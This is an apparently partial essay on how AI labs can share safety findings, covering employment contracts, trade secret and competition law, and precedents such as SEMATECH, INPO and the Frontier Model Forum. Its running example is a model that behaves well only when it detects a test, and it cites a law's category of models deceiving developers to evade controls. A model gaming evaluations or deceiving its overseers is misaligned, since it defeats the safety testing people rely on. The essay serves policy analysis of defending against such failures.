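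Sometimes just knowing that something can be done is valuable. In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "idea hazard" for a general idea that creates risk even without detailed instructions. He noted that merely showing that a nuclear bomb is possible makes others more likely to succeed in building one. People who know that a problem has a solution can justify spending far more on it.

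OpenAI gave an example in September 2026, though it concerned mathematics rather than safety. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), its researchers heard rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. OpenAI set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. About 88 hours after the first agents started, the model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which is to determine whether the equations for fluid motion can break down. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. "We were curious if ours could do it too," chief executive Sam Altman wrote, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

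The rumour was partly wrong. It concerned Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, who had solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity. Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from their work. OpenAI denied that its researchers or agents had seen any of it before its release, and said the proofs differed significantly. Even on OpenAI's account, an inaccurate rumour with no technical detail helped redirect a very expensive effort, though OpenAI also cited the new model's sudden improvement and might have tried the problems soon anyway.

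A safety finding may still contain a hint of this kind after the lab deletes figures, model names and training methods, and the lab can't take the hint back if the exchange later ends.

*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab deciding whether to publish proof of a dangerous capability. The warning lets defenders, such as people who patch software, reduce the risk of an accident. But it also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead, which may lead the rival to speed up its own research. More advanced labs lose more if that happens, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with proof of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

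A larger reward for publishing can raise the overall chance of an accident. In a second version of the example, it leads more labs to publish, but the rival speeds up after every warning. Ding gets a better result by adding a confidential channel to defenders that the rival can't observe. The share of advanced labs that report, publicly or confidentially, rises to 31%, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. Ding chose these numbers to illustrate the theory, so they aren't estimates for real labs.

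The result depends on the rival not finding out about confidential reports. In a hub, the evaluator who receives one may have lunch with the rival's researchers the same day, and they may learn something from the questions she starts asking.

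## What do contracts, secrecy law and competition law allow people to say?

At the invented lunch, the researcher spoke without planning to. Suppose instead that she decides in advance, without asking her employer, to tell her acquaintance at the rival lab that her company's model behaves well only when it detects a test. She thinks his team should check its own model. Her contract almost certainly forbids this, even if she leaves out the week of unattended work and the March release. Trade secret law may forbid it too, and whistleblower laws won't protect her, because they cover reports to people who can investigate or fix the problem at her company. Competition law matters least if she describes only the failure, but it becomes a serious problem if they start discussing release dates.

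California and federal law govern most of this in Berkeley. The London hub comes under British law, which differs in a few relevant ways.

### What her contract covers

An NDA usually defines confidential information very broadly. In a technology company's employment agreement, the definition typically includes all non-public information about products, research, plans and customers, even if nobody has marked it secret. Test results for an unreleased model clearly qualify. A good motive for sharing them makes no difference, because the definition depends on whether the information is public.

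Most NDAs exclude information that is already public (unless the person who signed leaked it) and information that the recipient already knew, got lawfully from someone else, or worked out independently. They also allow disclosures that a court or a law requires. These exclusions help the rival more than they help her. If his lab has found the same behaviour in its own model, her NDA doesn't stop him from talking about it. She still can't reveal her company's result, even if researchers elsewhere have published similar ones.

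She can discuss those published papers. She can probably also say that every lab should test for this behaviour, which many people in the field already believe. But if she says it with unusual urgency in the week after her team's discovery, he may guess what her team found, and her employer could reasonably complain that she had told him.

The simplest solution is for a researcher to get her employer's permission. Her duty of confidentiality exists for her employer's benefit, so her employer can release her from it, as labs do whenever they approve a paper or a talk. Labs can also agree on a channel in advance, such as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members have agreed to exchange some safety information. If a researcher talks without permission, the most likely penalty is dismissal. Most Californian employers can dismiss staff without proving that a leak caused a loss,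 but they would normally have to prove one to win substantial damages in court.

### Agreements not to criticise

An NDA protects information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even criticism based only on public facts. Suppose the researcher leaves her job and, citing only her old employer's published reports, tells people in the hub that it tests its models carelessly. She has kept to her NDA but would have broken a non-disparagement agreement. Praising the employer's unreleased model would break the NDA but not the non-disparagement agreement.

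In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements and to keep the agreements secret. People who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had refused, said the equity was worth at least 85% of his family's net worth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard departure papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

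Habryka of Lightcone then wrote publicly that Anthropic had used hidden agreements too. An Anthropic cofounder replied that the company had included standard non-disparagement terms in severance agreements and in some contracts outside the United States. He said the company had never tied these terms to vested equity and had been removing them since 1 June. He regretted that some agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention them. A former employee answered that his agreement had explicitly barred him from revealing that it existed. Anthropic released him when he asked. The cofounder also said that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and that the company would not enforce the agreements against people who raised safety concerns.

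Anthropic seems to have put less pressure on people than OpenAI did. The former employee had no equity to lose, and Anthropic paid them cash for signing and covered the cost of an independent lawyer. A startup founder pointed out that both clauses were standard in severance templates from a leading investor and a leading law firm. But outsiders rely heavily on former staff to learn how labs treat safety. If such agreements are secret, people in a hub can't tell whether a former employee who doesn't criticize a lab is content or has promised not to complain.

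That former employee's agreement did allow him to report crimes to the police, report regulatory breaches to a regulator, and make disclosures that British whistleblowing law protects. None of these exceptions would have let him warn a researcher at another lab.

In October 2024, Anthropic added a promise to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages the risks of its models, that no non-disparagement clause would stop people from raising safety concerns about the company or from revealing that the clause existed. Both companies' changes concern criticism, and people must still protect confidential information. The labs don't publish their standard employment contracts, so outsiders can't compare their current confidentiality clauses.

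### Trade secrets and loose talk

Trade secret law can bind people who never signed anything, including a rival lab's researcher who hears a secret over lunch. Under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, almost any business, scientific or technical information can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. It must have economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it by proper means, and its owner must have taken "reasonable measures" to keep it secret.

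A training method that works obviously has this kind of value. Knowledge that a method failed can have it too, since a rival who learns that the method produces a model that behaves well only during tests can avoid paying to try it. The case is weaker for the fact alone that a model can tell when it is being tested. Disclosing that might embarrass the company more than it would help a competitor, and embarrassment alone probably doesn't meet the Act's requirement of economic value.

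The rival also takes a risk by listening. If he uses a trade secret when he knows, or has reason to know, that she had a duty to keep it, her employer can sue him and his company. He would find it hard to claim he didn't know this if the secret was a result from a competitor's unreleased model. A court can order his company to stop using the information and to pay for the loss. If the misuse was wilful and malicious, the court can award up to twice that amount on top. A careful lab might therefore tell its staff to end such conversations.

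Her employer may also lose trade secret protection if its staff talk too freely. The US Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who discloses a trade secret to people with no duty to keep it confidential loses the right to it. A single unauthorised remark by an employee doesn't usually end protection, because the owner didn't choose to disclose anything. The risk is greater when the employer tolerates regular disclosures. Suppose a lab pays for desks in a hub, knows that its staff discuss unreleased work there over dinner, and never tells them to stop. If the lab later sues someone for taking the same information, the defendant can argue that the lab didn't take reasonable measures to keep it secret.

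The Chatham House Rule doesn't keep information confidential, since it expressly lets people use what they hear. A hub could ask everyone who enters to sign an NDA, which would give the labs a much better legal position. But the NDA would also stop people from using safety findings they heard there, unless somebody wrote an exception for those findings and could explain how to distinguish them from hints about capabilities.

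Secrets are harder to keep in California because the state doesn't enforce non-compete clauses, which stop people from joining a competitor for some time after they leave a job. The ban dates from 1872, and since 2024 a Californian statute has made such clauses void wherever the employee signed them. A researcher can therefore leave one lab and immediately join a rival. She can take her general skill and experience but not her old employer's secrets, though the two are hard to separate in practice. California's courts have also refused to block a move just because the new job would make disclosure likely.

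British courts enforce non-compete clauses if they consider them reasonable. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them to keep some British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. A researcher who leaves such a job for a desk in the London hub will know less about her old lab's current work by the time she can join another lab.

### Reporting to an authority

If the researcher instead takes the same information to California's Attorney General, the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, may protect her. Since 1 January 2026, it has barred frontier AI developers from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers and from using contracts to stop them. It covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, which probably includes someone who tests models for deception. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal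 authority, a manager, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

She must also have reasonable cause to believe either that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken SB 53. The Act defines a catastrophic risk, roughly, as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Many safety findings fall well short of that threshold. But the Act also forbids, among other things, materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. She might have a good case on this second ground if her company had told the public that its tests showed the model was safe, while knowing that the model recognised the tests.

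SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception appears only in an evaluation designed to provoke it. Her company may therefore not have to report what her team found, and the authorities may learn of it only if she tells them.

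Other laws protect reports of wrongdoing more generally. California's main whistleblower statute covers employees who tell an authority about a breach of almost any law, but it doesn't stop employers from acting against people who reveal trade secrets. The Defend Trade Secrets Act partly fills that gap by protecting people from liability under trade secret law when they reveal a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of the law. Another federal rule bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from talking to the Securities and Exchange Commission about possible violations of securities law.

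In the EU, whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. Employees can report inside the company or go directly to an authority. They can go public only in limited circumstances, for example if the authority failed to act in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Even then, the protection covers public disclosure, so a private tip to a competitor wouldn't qualify.

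None of these provisions includes the rival or the nonprofit evaluator, and lawmakers had good reasons to leave them out. An authority can investigate a report and has no product to sell. A rival gains commercially from the same information, and a court would struggle to tell a warning meant to protect the public from an ordinary leak. An evaluator has no commercial interest but can't compel anyone to act. She can receive the finding safely only if the lab has agreed to share it with her.

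This arrangement protects the researcher when she speaks to people who can punish her company, such as the Attorney General, but not when she speaks to people at the rival lab, who are most able to use what she knows. If the rival's model has the same flaw, a confidential report about her own company may do nothing to fix it, because the Attorney General can't retrain that model.

The visitor from a government institute is a harder case, because an American institute might count as a "federal authority" under SB 53, but the British one doesn't. A remark over lunch would also be a poor way to make a report, because the employee might later have to prove what she said and what she believed at the time.

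### Why release dates are riskier than test results

A researcher's employer can remove the contract and trade secret problems by giving permission, because those rules protect the employer. Competition law protects customers, so two labs can still break it by sharing information, even if both agree to share it.

The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, mainly those that fix prices, divide up markets or restrict output. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In either case, whoever brings the case must first prove that there was an agreement.

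*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) applies these rules to AI labs. Felstead thinks testing each other's models, sharing incident reports and building models together for safety research are unlikely to raise serious concerns, and that most such work would survive a legal challenge. The researcher's account of her model's failure is the same kind of technical information.

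The March date is riskier. Felstead gives projected release dates and pricing plans as examples of information that could soften competition even without any agreement. A lab that knows its rival has delayed a release until March may take longer over its own. He also notes that access to an unreleased model might let a competitor infer market-sensitive facts. The remark about a week of unattended work could do the same.

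If the rival replied that his lab would also wait until April, and she said that sounded wise, the conversation would start to look like an agreement to restrict output. Researchers rarely have the authority to commit their companies, but someone suing the labs could use the exchange as evidence that more senior people had an understanding.

Agreements to delay work carry the most risk under competition law, even when everyone involved is worried about safety. Felstead examined four versions of a scheme by Alaga and Schuett in which labs would pause work after a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. A lab that pauses without any understanding with the others has made no agreement. If the labs sign a contract to pause together, a court might condemn it without considering their reasons. In another version, each lab promises the same outside auditor that it will pause whenever any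 lab's model fails. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective tests would at least give the labs an argument for the rule of reason. If a law requires the pause, the labs do not breach competition law by pausing.

In Europe, a company can break competition law just by listening to a rival's plans. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's highest court held that a single meeting at which competitors exchange sensitive plans can be enough. Courts presume that a company that hears such plans and stays in the market takes them into account. British law takes much the same approach, so a researcher who hears a rival's release date in the London hub should say she doesn't want to know it, then report the conversation to her company's lawyers.

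In the United States, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives extra protection to rivals who do research together. Courts must judge their ventures under the rule of reason, and partners who notify the government face ordinary rather than triple damages. The Act covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. But Felstead points out that the rule-of-reason guarantee applies to people "making or performing a contract". A signed testing agreement between two labs may well qualify, but a casual conversation between two employees doesn't. He also thinks the Act may not cover agreements to pause, because it excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or distribution of a product.

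Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, similarly argued in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that labs have more room for collective safety work under existing law than the debate about a special waiver suggests.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

Labs' lawyers still have reason to be cautious. On 18 September 2026, four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow the development of competing products. The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* want to represent subscribers across the country.

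The lawsuit arose from an essay of 12 September in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed that day. Amodei had written that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI didn't think it needed to wait for an exemption before starting.

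According to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, the plaintiffs rely on press reports and the executives' own public statements. They have no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and they don't claim that the safety concerns are false. They treat the companies' request for a waiver as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and the decision to go ahead without one as proof of intent. If a court accepted the request as proof, companies would have a reason not to ask whether a plan was legal.

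The plaintiffs still have to prove an agreement, and the Supreme Court held in 2007 that companies don't break Section 1 merely by behaving alike. Executives who praise a competitor's essay may not have agreed to anything. The plaintiffs' stronger evidence is probably a statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, though it doesn't show what they discussed. Plaintiffs in a later case would no doubt ask for messages between labs' employees, and a hub's shared Slack would be an obvious source.

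### The missing guidelines

In 2000, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal competition law, issued guidelines on how they would judge collaborations between competitors. The guidelines, which companies could consult until December 2024, included "safety zones" for arrangements that the agencies would presume lawful. One applied to partners with a combined market share of 20% or less, and another to research projects with at least three independent competitors that could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts that either would have helped frontier labs much, because there are so few of them that a project involving several would have trouble qualifying.

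When the agencies withdrew the guidelines, they said the case law had changed and the analytical methods were out of date, according to Mondaq's *The FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment on Antitrust Guidance*. Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, dissented. He later said the withdrawal had "left millions of businesses in the dark", as quoted in Berger's *DOJ and FTC Seek Public Input for Guidance on Business Collaborations*.

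On 23 February 2026, the DOJ and FTC opened a public inquiry into what new guidance on collaboration between competitors should cover, as DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026) reported. The FTC listed information and data sharing among the possible subjects. The agencies were still working on the guidance in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and in November antitrust experts were still calling for guidance on AI safety.

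In the meantime, a lab can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which describes how the department would probably respond to a specific plan. Such a letter could be useful for a formal exchange of test results. But nobody can request one for every conversation in a hub, and no official guidance prevents private lawsuits such as *Buist*.

### An exemption for AI safety

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange signs of a cyberattack, and ways to defend against one, without breaking competition law. In 2025, the Law Reform Institute drafted a similar bill for AI, the Collaboration on Frontier Model Risks Act. It would let companies exchange information or assistance "relating to a frontier model risk" to prevent, investigate or mitigate that risk. Competition agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct that the exemption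 would otherwise allow.

Felstead thinks the proposal has considerable merit because labs, like companies under cyberattack, may need to warn each other quickly. But a sign of a cyberattack is often a narrow technical fact, such as the internet address it came from, that reveals little about the victim's products. A warning about an AI model can reveal far more, as Anthropic's disclosure about Mythos did. The draft might even cover the March release date, because the failure caused the delay and so the date "relates to" the risk.

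The 2015 Act has also been an unreliable model. Congress wrote it to expire on 30 September 2025, let it lapse, revived it that November, and extended it again in early 2026, but only until 30 September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it now needs to check first whether Congress has extended it again.

By September 2026, senators had tried to attach an AI antitrust exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). The labs had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). The Trump administration's term, "moat-digging", implies that the labs want protection from competitors. FTC Chair Ferguson also doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time (Law360,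 *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of unnamed antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals who agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Almost none wanted Congress to write a special exemption, though many would have welcomed guidance. One pointed to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that Congress would write rules that technology soon made obsolete, whereas agencies can easily change their guidance.

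A panellist also cited a 1978 Supreme Court case, *National Society of Professional Engineers*. The society had banned competitive bidding and argued that low prices would lead to unsafe work, but the Court refused to accept safety as a reason to suppress competition. That precedent is a serious obstacle for labs that want to justify a joint delay under existing law. An exemption would remove the obstacle, which is probably the best argument for one.

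However, the panel was answering a question about slowdowns, and its objections are much weaker against an exemption that covers only technical findings. Such an exemption would be safer, but most exchanges of findings are probably lawful already, so it would change less and would mainly help by reassuring cautious lawyers.

Labs that also operate in Europe would still be subject to European competition law even if they had an American exemption. The European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004, and its only informal safe harbour for standards agreed between competitors covers sustainability, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Europe has a general exemption for some joint research and development, but a casual exchange in a shared workspace wouldn't meet its conditions.

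The American draft would protect the researcher from claims under competition law, but it would not give her permission to speak either. Her employer could still dismiss her for breaking her NDA.

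## What have research consortia of rival firms shown?

In 1987, fourteen American chipmakers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, founded a joint research company called SEMATECH. From 1988, they sent engineers to work together at its site in Austin, Texas. Like the lab researchers in a Berkeley hub, these engineers worked for rivals and shared a building. But their employers had sent them there to share knowledge, and had agreed beforehand who could use the results.

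### Fourteen chipmakers in Austin

Japanese chipmakers had taken a growing share of the world market in the early 1980s, and American firms feared them more than each other. The US Department of Defense didn't want to depend on foreign chips, so it paid just under half of SEMATECH's annual budget of about $200 million. Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, report that the consortium admitted only American-owned firms and turned down a US subsidiary of Hitachi in 1988.

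The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which Congress later extended to joint production, had already reduced the antitrust risk of such ventures. Ham, Linden and Appleyard report in *The Evolving Role of Semiconductor Consortia in the United States and Japan* that firms had registered more than 575 research consortia by the end of 1995. Lower antitrust risk did not ensure that consortia worked well. The Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, an earlier consortium in Austin, got few of its members' best researchers and struggled to persuade members to use what it produced.

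SEMATECH relied more heavily on borrowed staff. About 220 of its 400 technical employees were "assignees", who came from member firms for 6 to 30 months and then took what they had learned back to those firms. When the General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, surveyed members' executives in 1991, several said the consortium's technology spread most easily through "people-to-people interaction". That fits the studies of neighbouring firms, although the executives had some reason to praise an arrangement they had paid to join.

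The founders had planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but members were unwilling to bring their own processes to Austin. A chipmaker's costs depend heavily on its yield (the share of its chips that work), and each firm had spent years learning how to raise it. IBM and AT&T helped break the deadlock by each giving the consortium a process for making a memory chip. Both companies made chips largely for their own equipment, so they probably had less to lose than firms whose main business was selling chips.

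Browning, Beyer and Shetler (1995), in *Building Cooperation in a Competitive Industry*, used observation, interviews and archives to trace how cooperation grew at the SEMATECH consortium. They describe early disorder and ambiguity. The consortium had no permanent chief executive until July 1988, when Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, took the job. A "moral community" then developed, in which people and firms contributed to the industry without expecting a specific return soon. More settled ways of working grew out of this community.

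SEMATECH had by-laws and a compulsory fee from the beginning, so its members were already bound by a contract when they acted generously. Their cooperation therefore doesn't show that trust should develop before anyone writes rules. Browning and colleagues also studied only one consortium and built their explanation from what they saw there, so they couldn't test whether the generosity caused the cooperation or followed from it.

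### From processes to machines

SEMATECH eventually turned to an easier subject, the machines its members bought from the same suppliers. A more reliable etching machine helped every member, and none had to reveal how they would use it. This was precompetitive research, which rival firms do jointly because it helps all of them and doesn't decide who wins customers. SEMATECH's spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half its budget.

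SEMATECH's by-laws at first restricted who could use its results. A supplier that developed a machine with SEMATECH's help could not sell it to non-members for a year. Members also had exclusive use of the consortium's knowledge for two years, after which other American firms could license it for a nominal fee. Suppliers disliked losing a year of sales to non-members, who objected even more strongly. SEMATECH suspended the one-year rule in late 1991 and also dropped the two-year rule. Members kept the right to buy new equipment first, which gave them a lead of six to nine months.

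SEMATECH's shift in focus made cooperation easier for most members but less valuable to those who had joined for the research that proved hardest to share. LSI Logic and Micron left in 1992 and Harris in 1993. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had drifted from its original aim of developing processes for more advanced chips and was handing out cash to equipment companies.

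Smaller chipmakers thought the consortium served its largest members. Each member paid 1% of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $50 million would have paid 2%, while one with sales of $3 billion would have paid 0.5%. Executives at smaller firms such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the fee or spare their best engineers for a year. Larger members also reputedly had more say over the research.

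### What happened to research spending

Irwin and Klenow tested two explanations of how SEMATECH helped its members. The consortium might have committed them to spend more on research that also benefits other firms, which each member would otherwise leave to others. Or it might have let them share research they had been duplicating, and so spend less.

Irwin and Klenow used the accounts of 71 American semiconductor firms from 1970 to 1993 to compare how research spending changed, as a share of sales, at members of SEMATECH and at non-members. They controlled for each firm's age, its usual level of spending and industry-wide conditions in each year. After SEMATECH opened, members' research spending as a share of sales was 1.0 to 1.8 percentage points lower than the comparison with non-members would predict. Using a middle figure of 1.4 points, Irwin and Klenow estimated the reduction at about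 $300 million a year, or 9% of the research spending of all the firms in their data.

In their model, even mediocre joint research can save members money. Suppose all fourteen members are the same size and each pays 1% of sales, which the government matches. The consortium then has a budget equal to 28% of one member's sales. If a dollar of its research is worth θ dollars of a member's own research, the member can cut its own spending by 28θ% of sales and know as much as before. After the fee, its total spending falls by (28θ − 1)% of sales. Irwin and Klenow estimated a fall of 1.4 points, which implies a θ of about 0.09, so a dollar spent in Austin needed to replace only about nine cents of a member's own research.

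The estimate has weaknesses. The data included only six of the fourteen founders, because the others, such as IBM and Motorola, were not mainly semiconductor companies. Firms also chose whether to join, and Irwin and Klenow found no good way to correct for that beyond comparing each firm with its own past. Members' average research spending rose from 10.5% of sales to 11.4%, while non-members' rose from 7.4% to 11.3%. The result therefore depends on non-members being a fair guide to what members would have done without SEMATECH. When the two economists asked all fourteen firms, only five replied. Three said SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said it had reduced it.

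Irwin and Klenow could say little about productivity, because it varied too much from year to year. Members' profits rose, but at about the same time the dollar fell and a trade agreement with Japan reduced foreign competition. Intel believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production, in return for spending about $17 million a year.

Lower spending would be a mixed result for AI safety. A chipmaker that stops repeating its rivals' equipment tests saves money and probably loses little, but an AI lab that drops a safety test because a competitor has run a similar one might miss a flaw that only its own model has.

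### Drug companies that published everything

The SNP Consortium gave its results to everyone, which avoided disputes over who could use them. A SNP is a place in human DNA where people commonly differ by a single letter, and researchers use these differences to look for genes involved in disease. In 1999, ten large drug companies and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, agreed to pay for a public catalogue of SNPs. Each company contributed about $3 million, and the Trust contributed $14 million.

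The companies feared that smaller genetics firms would patent the markers and charge for their use. The consortium therefore filed patent applications, which it never meant to enforce, to prove when it had found each marker and stop anyone else from claiming it. Its members got the data no earlier than the public. The consortium had aimed to find 300,000 markers in two years, and by early 2001 it and the publicly funded genome project had published a map of 1.42 million.

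The drug companies shared costs but hardly any knowledge. University and charity-funded laboratories did the sequencing, so no company had to tell another what it knew, and they could all still compete to develop drugs from the results. AI labs could jointly pay for public safety tests in much the same way. But this approach wouldn't help the researcher in the lunch example, whose finding came from inside her employer's unreleased model.

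### Nuclear operators that shared their failures

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) deals with failures that start inside its members' plants. American utilities founded it in December 1979, nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident became much worse because a relief valve stuck open and the operators didn't realise for more than two hours. The same kind of valve had stuck open in 1977 at Davis-Besse, a similar reactor in Ohio. The crew there noticed after about 20 minutes, but nobody made sure the operators at Three Mile Island learned from the incident.

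INPO collects reports of such events, works out which ones matter elsewhere and sends the lessons to every operator. It also inspects each plant about every two years, with teams that include staff from other utilities. INPO keeps the reports and ratings confidential so that plants will be frank about their mistakes. But it shows the ratings to the chief executives of all the utilities at an annual meeting, so an executive whose plant has done badly has to be there while his peers see the result. The industry's own insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, requires INPO membership and considers the ratings when it sets premiums.

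Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant could turn the public and regulators against every plant. That shared risk gave well-run utilities a reason to help badly run ones. An AI disaster might have the same effect on the labs, though a lab could also hope to win customers from a disgraced competitor.

Peer pressure had limits even at INPO. Its inspectors criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant's managers did not fix the problems. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote a severe letter to the utility's directors, which carried more weight because the regulator had already closed the plant. The utility's two most senior executives soon left.

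INPO is an imperfect guide to sharing between competitors because, in its early years, most utilities had a regional monopoly. Telling another operator about a faulty valve didn't lose them customers. Frontier labs, however, sell similar products to the same people. The American commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a similar institute for offshore drilling, where companies do compete. It wanted the institute to be independent of the industry's main lobby group, but the industry set up its new safety centre inside that group.

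### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The closest equivalent among AI labs is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025, all of them signed a voluntary agreement to exchange safety information, after their lawyers and technical experts had worked on it for about a year. The forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three categories of information that members can share: vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (techniques for getting past a model's safeguards); threats, such as signs that someone is trying to break into a model; and "capabilities of concern", which could cause large-scale harm.

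The last category includes help with biological or nuclear weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy", so the agreement is meant to cover some hints about capabilities. In the invented lunch conversation, the week of unattended work would arguably fall into this category, and the model's good behaviour under test would probably count as a weakness that compromises safety. The March release date would not fit any of the categories.

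The members limit the damage by restricting what a recipient may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) permits nine uses, all meant to make models safer or more secure. For example, a lab can use a rival's report to design tests, strengthen safeguards or create training data that fixes a known safety gap. This restriction works fairly well for a list of jailbreaks, because a lab can control who opens the file. It is much harder to apply to the fact that a rival's model can work alone for a week, because people who know this can't forget it when they discuss their own lab's research plans.

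Outsiders know little about how much the members exchange. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades labs on safety, found it unclear how the agreement was being used. Three months later, Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It credited the exchange with helping firms make their systems safer. The Forum had also used the shared material to write guidance on prompts that could serve either research or an attack. But its public updates omit the number of reports, the members that sent them and any example of a flaw that one lab fixed because another had warned it. INPO also keeps much of its work secret, but a regulator can independently check its members' plants.

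The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report from April 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share ways of detecting distillation by Chinese companies. Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. All three labs want to stop these attacks, and they can share information about them while revealing relatively little about their own research. SEMATECH's members also had a common foreign competitor when it began, so it is not surprising that this kind of sharing came early.

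The members still seem unsure what they may legally share. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's director told a congressional subcommittee in June that effective sharing depends on clear guidance about antitrust and export-control law, and that guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. He also wanted to know when the public could obtain information that companies had volunteered to the government. INPO's reports had raised the same question, and in 1992 a federal appeals court let the nuclear regulator withhold the ones it had received voluntarily.

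The Forum has since produced a method for comparing jailbreaks, described in its *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*. An assessor scores the dangerous abilities a jailbreak unlocks, how widely it works, and how easy it is to find and use. Labs that agree on which jailbreaks are serious can send each other fewer and more useful warnings. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and still has to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar scores.

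It also plans to test sharing with frontier companies that are not members. This would help because a flaw that all six members know about may remain unfixed in models from xAI or Chinese labs.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a stronger body, which they hope to launch by early 2027, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). It is modeled on FINRA, the industry organization that regulates American brokerage firms. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. The labs had wanted federal oversight, but a draft White House order failed to win enough support within the administration. They have not explained how the new body would enforce its standards. FINRA works under a federal regulator and can expel a firm from the business, and INPO is backed by both a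 regulator and an insurer. A purely voluntary authority might struggle to deal with an AI equivalent of Peach Bottom.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

OpenAI and Anthropic also exchanged findings directly when they tested each other's models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results that August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 through the same kind of connection that paying developers use. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Both labs relaxed some of their models' safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

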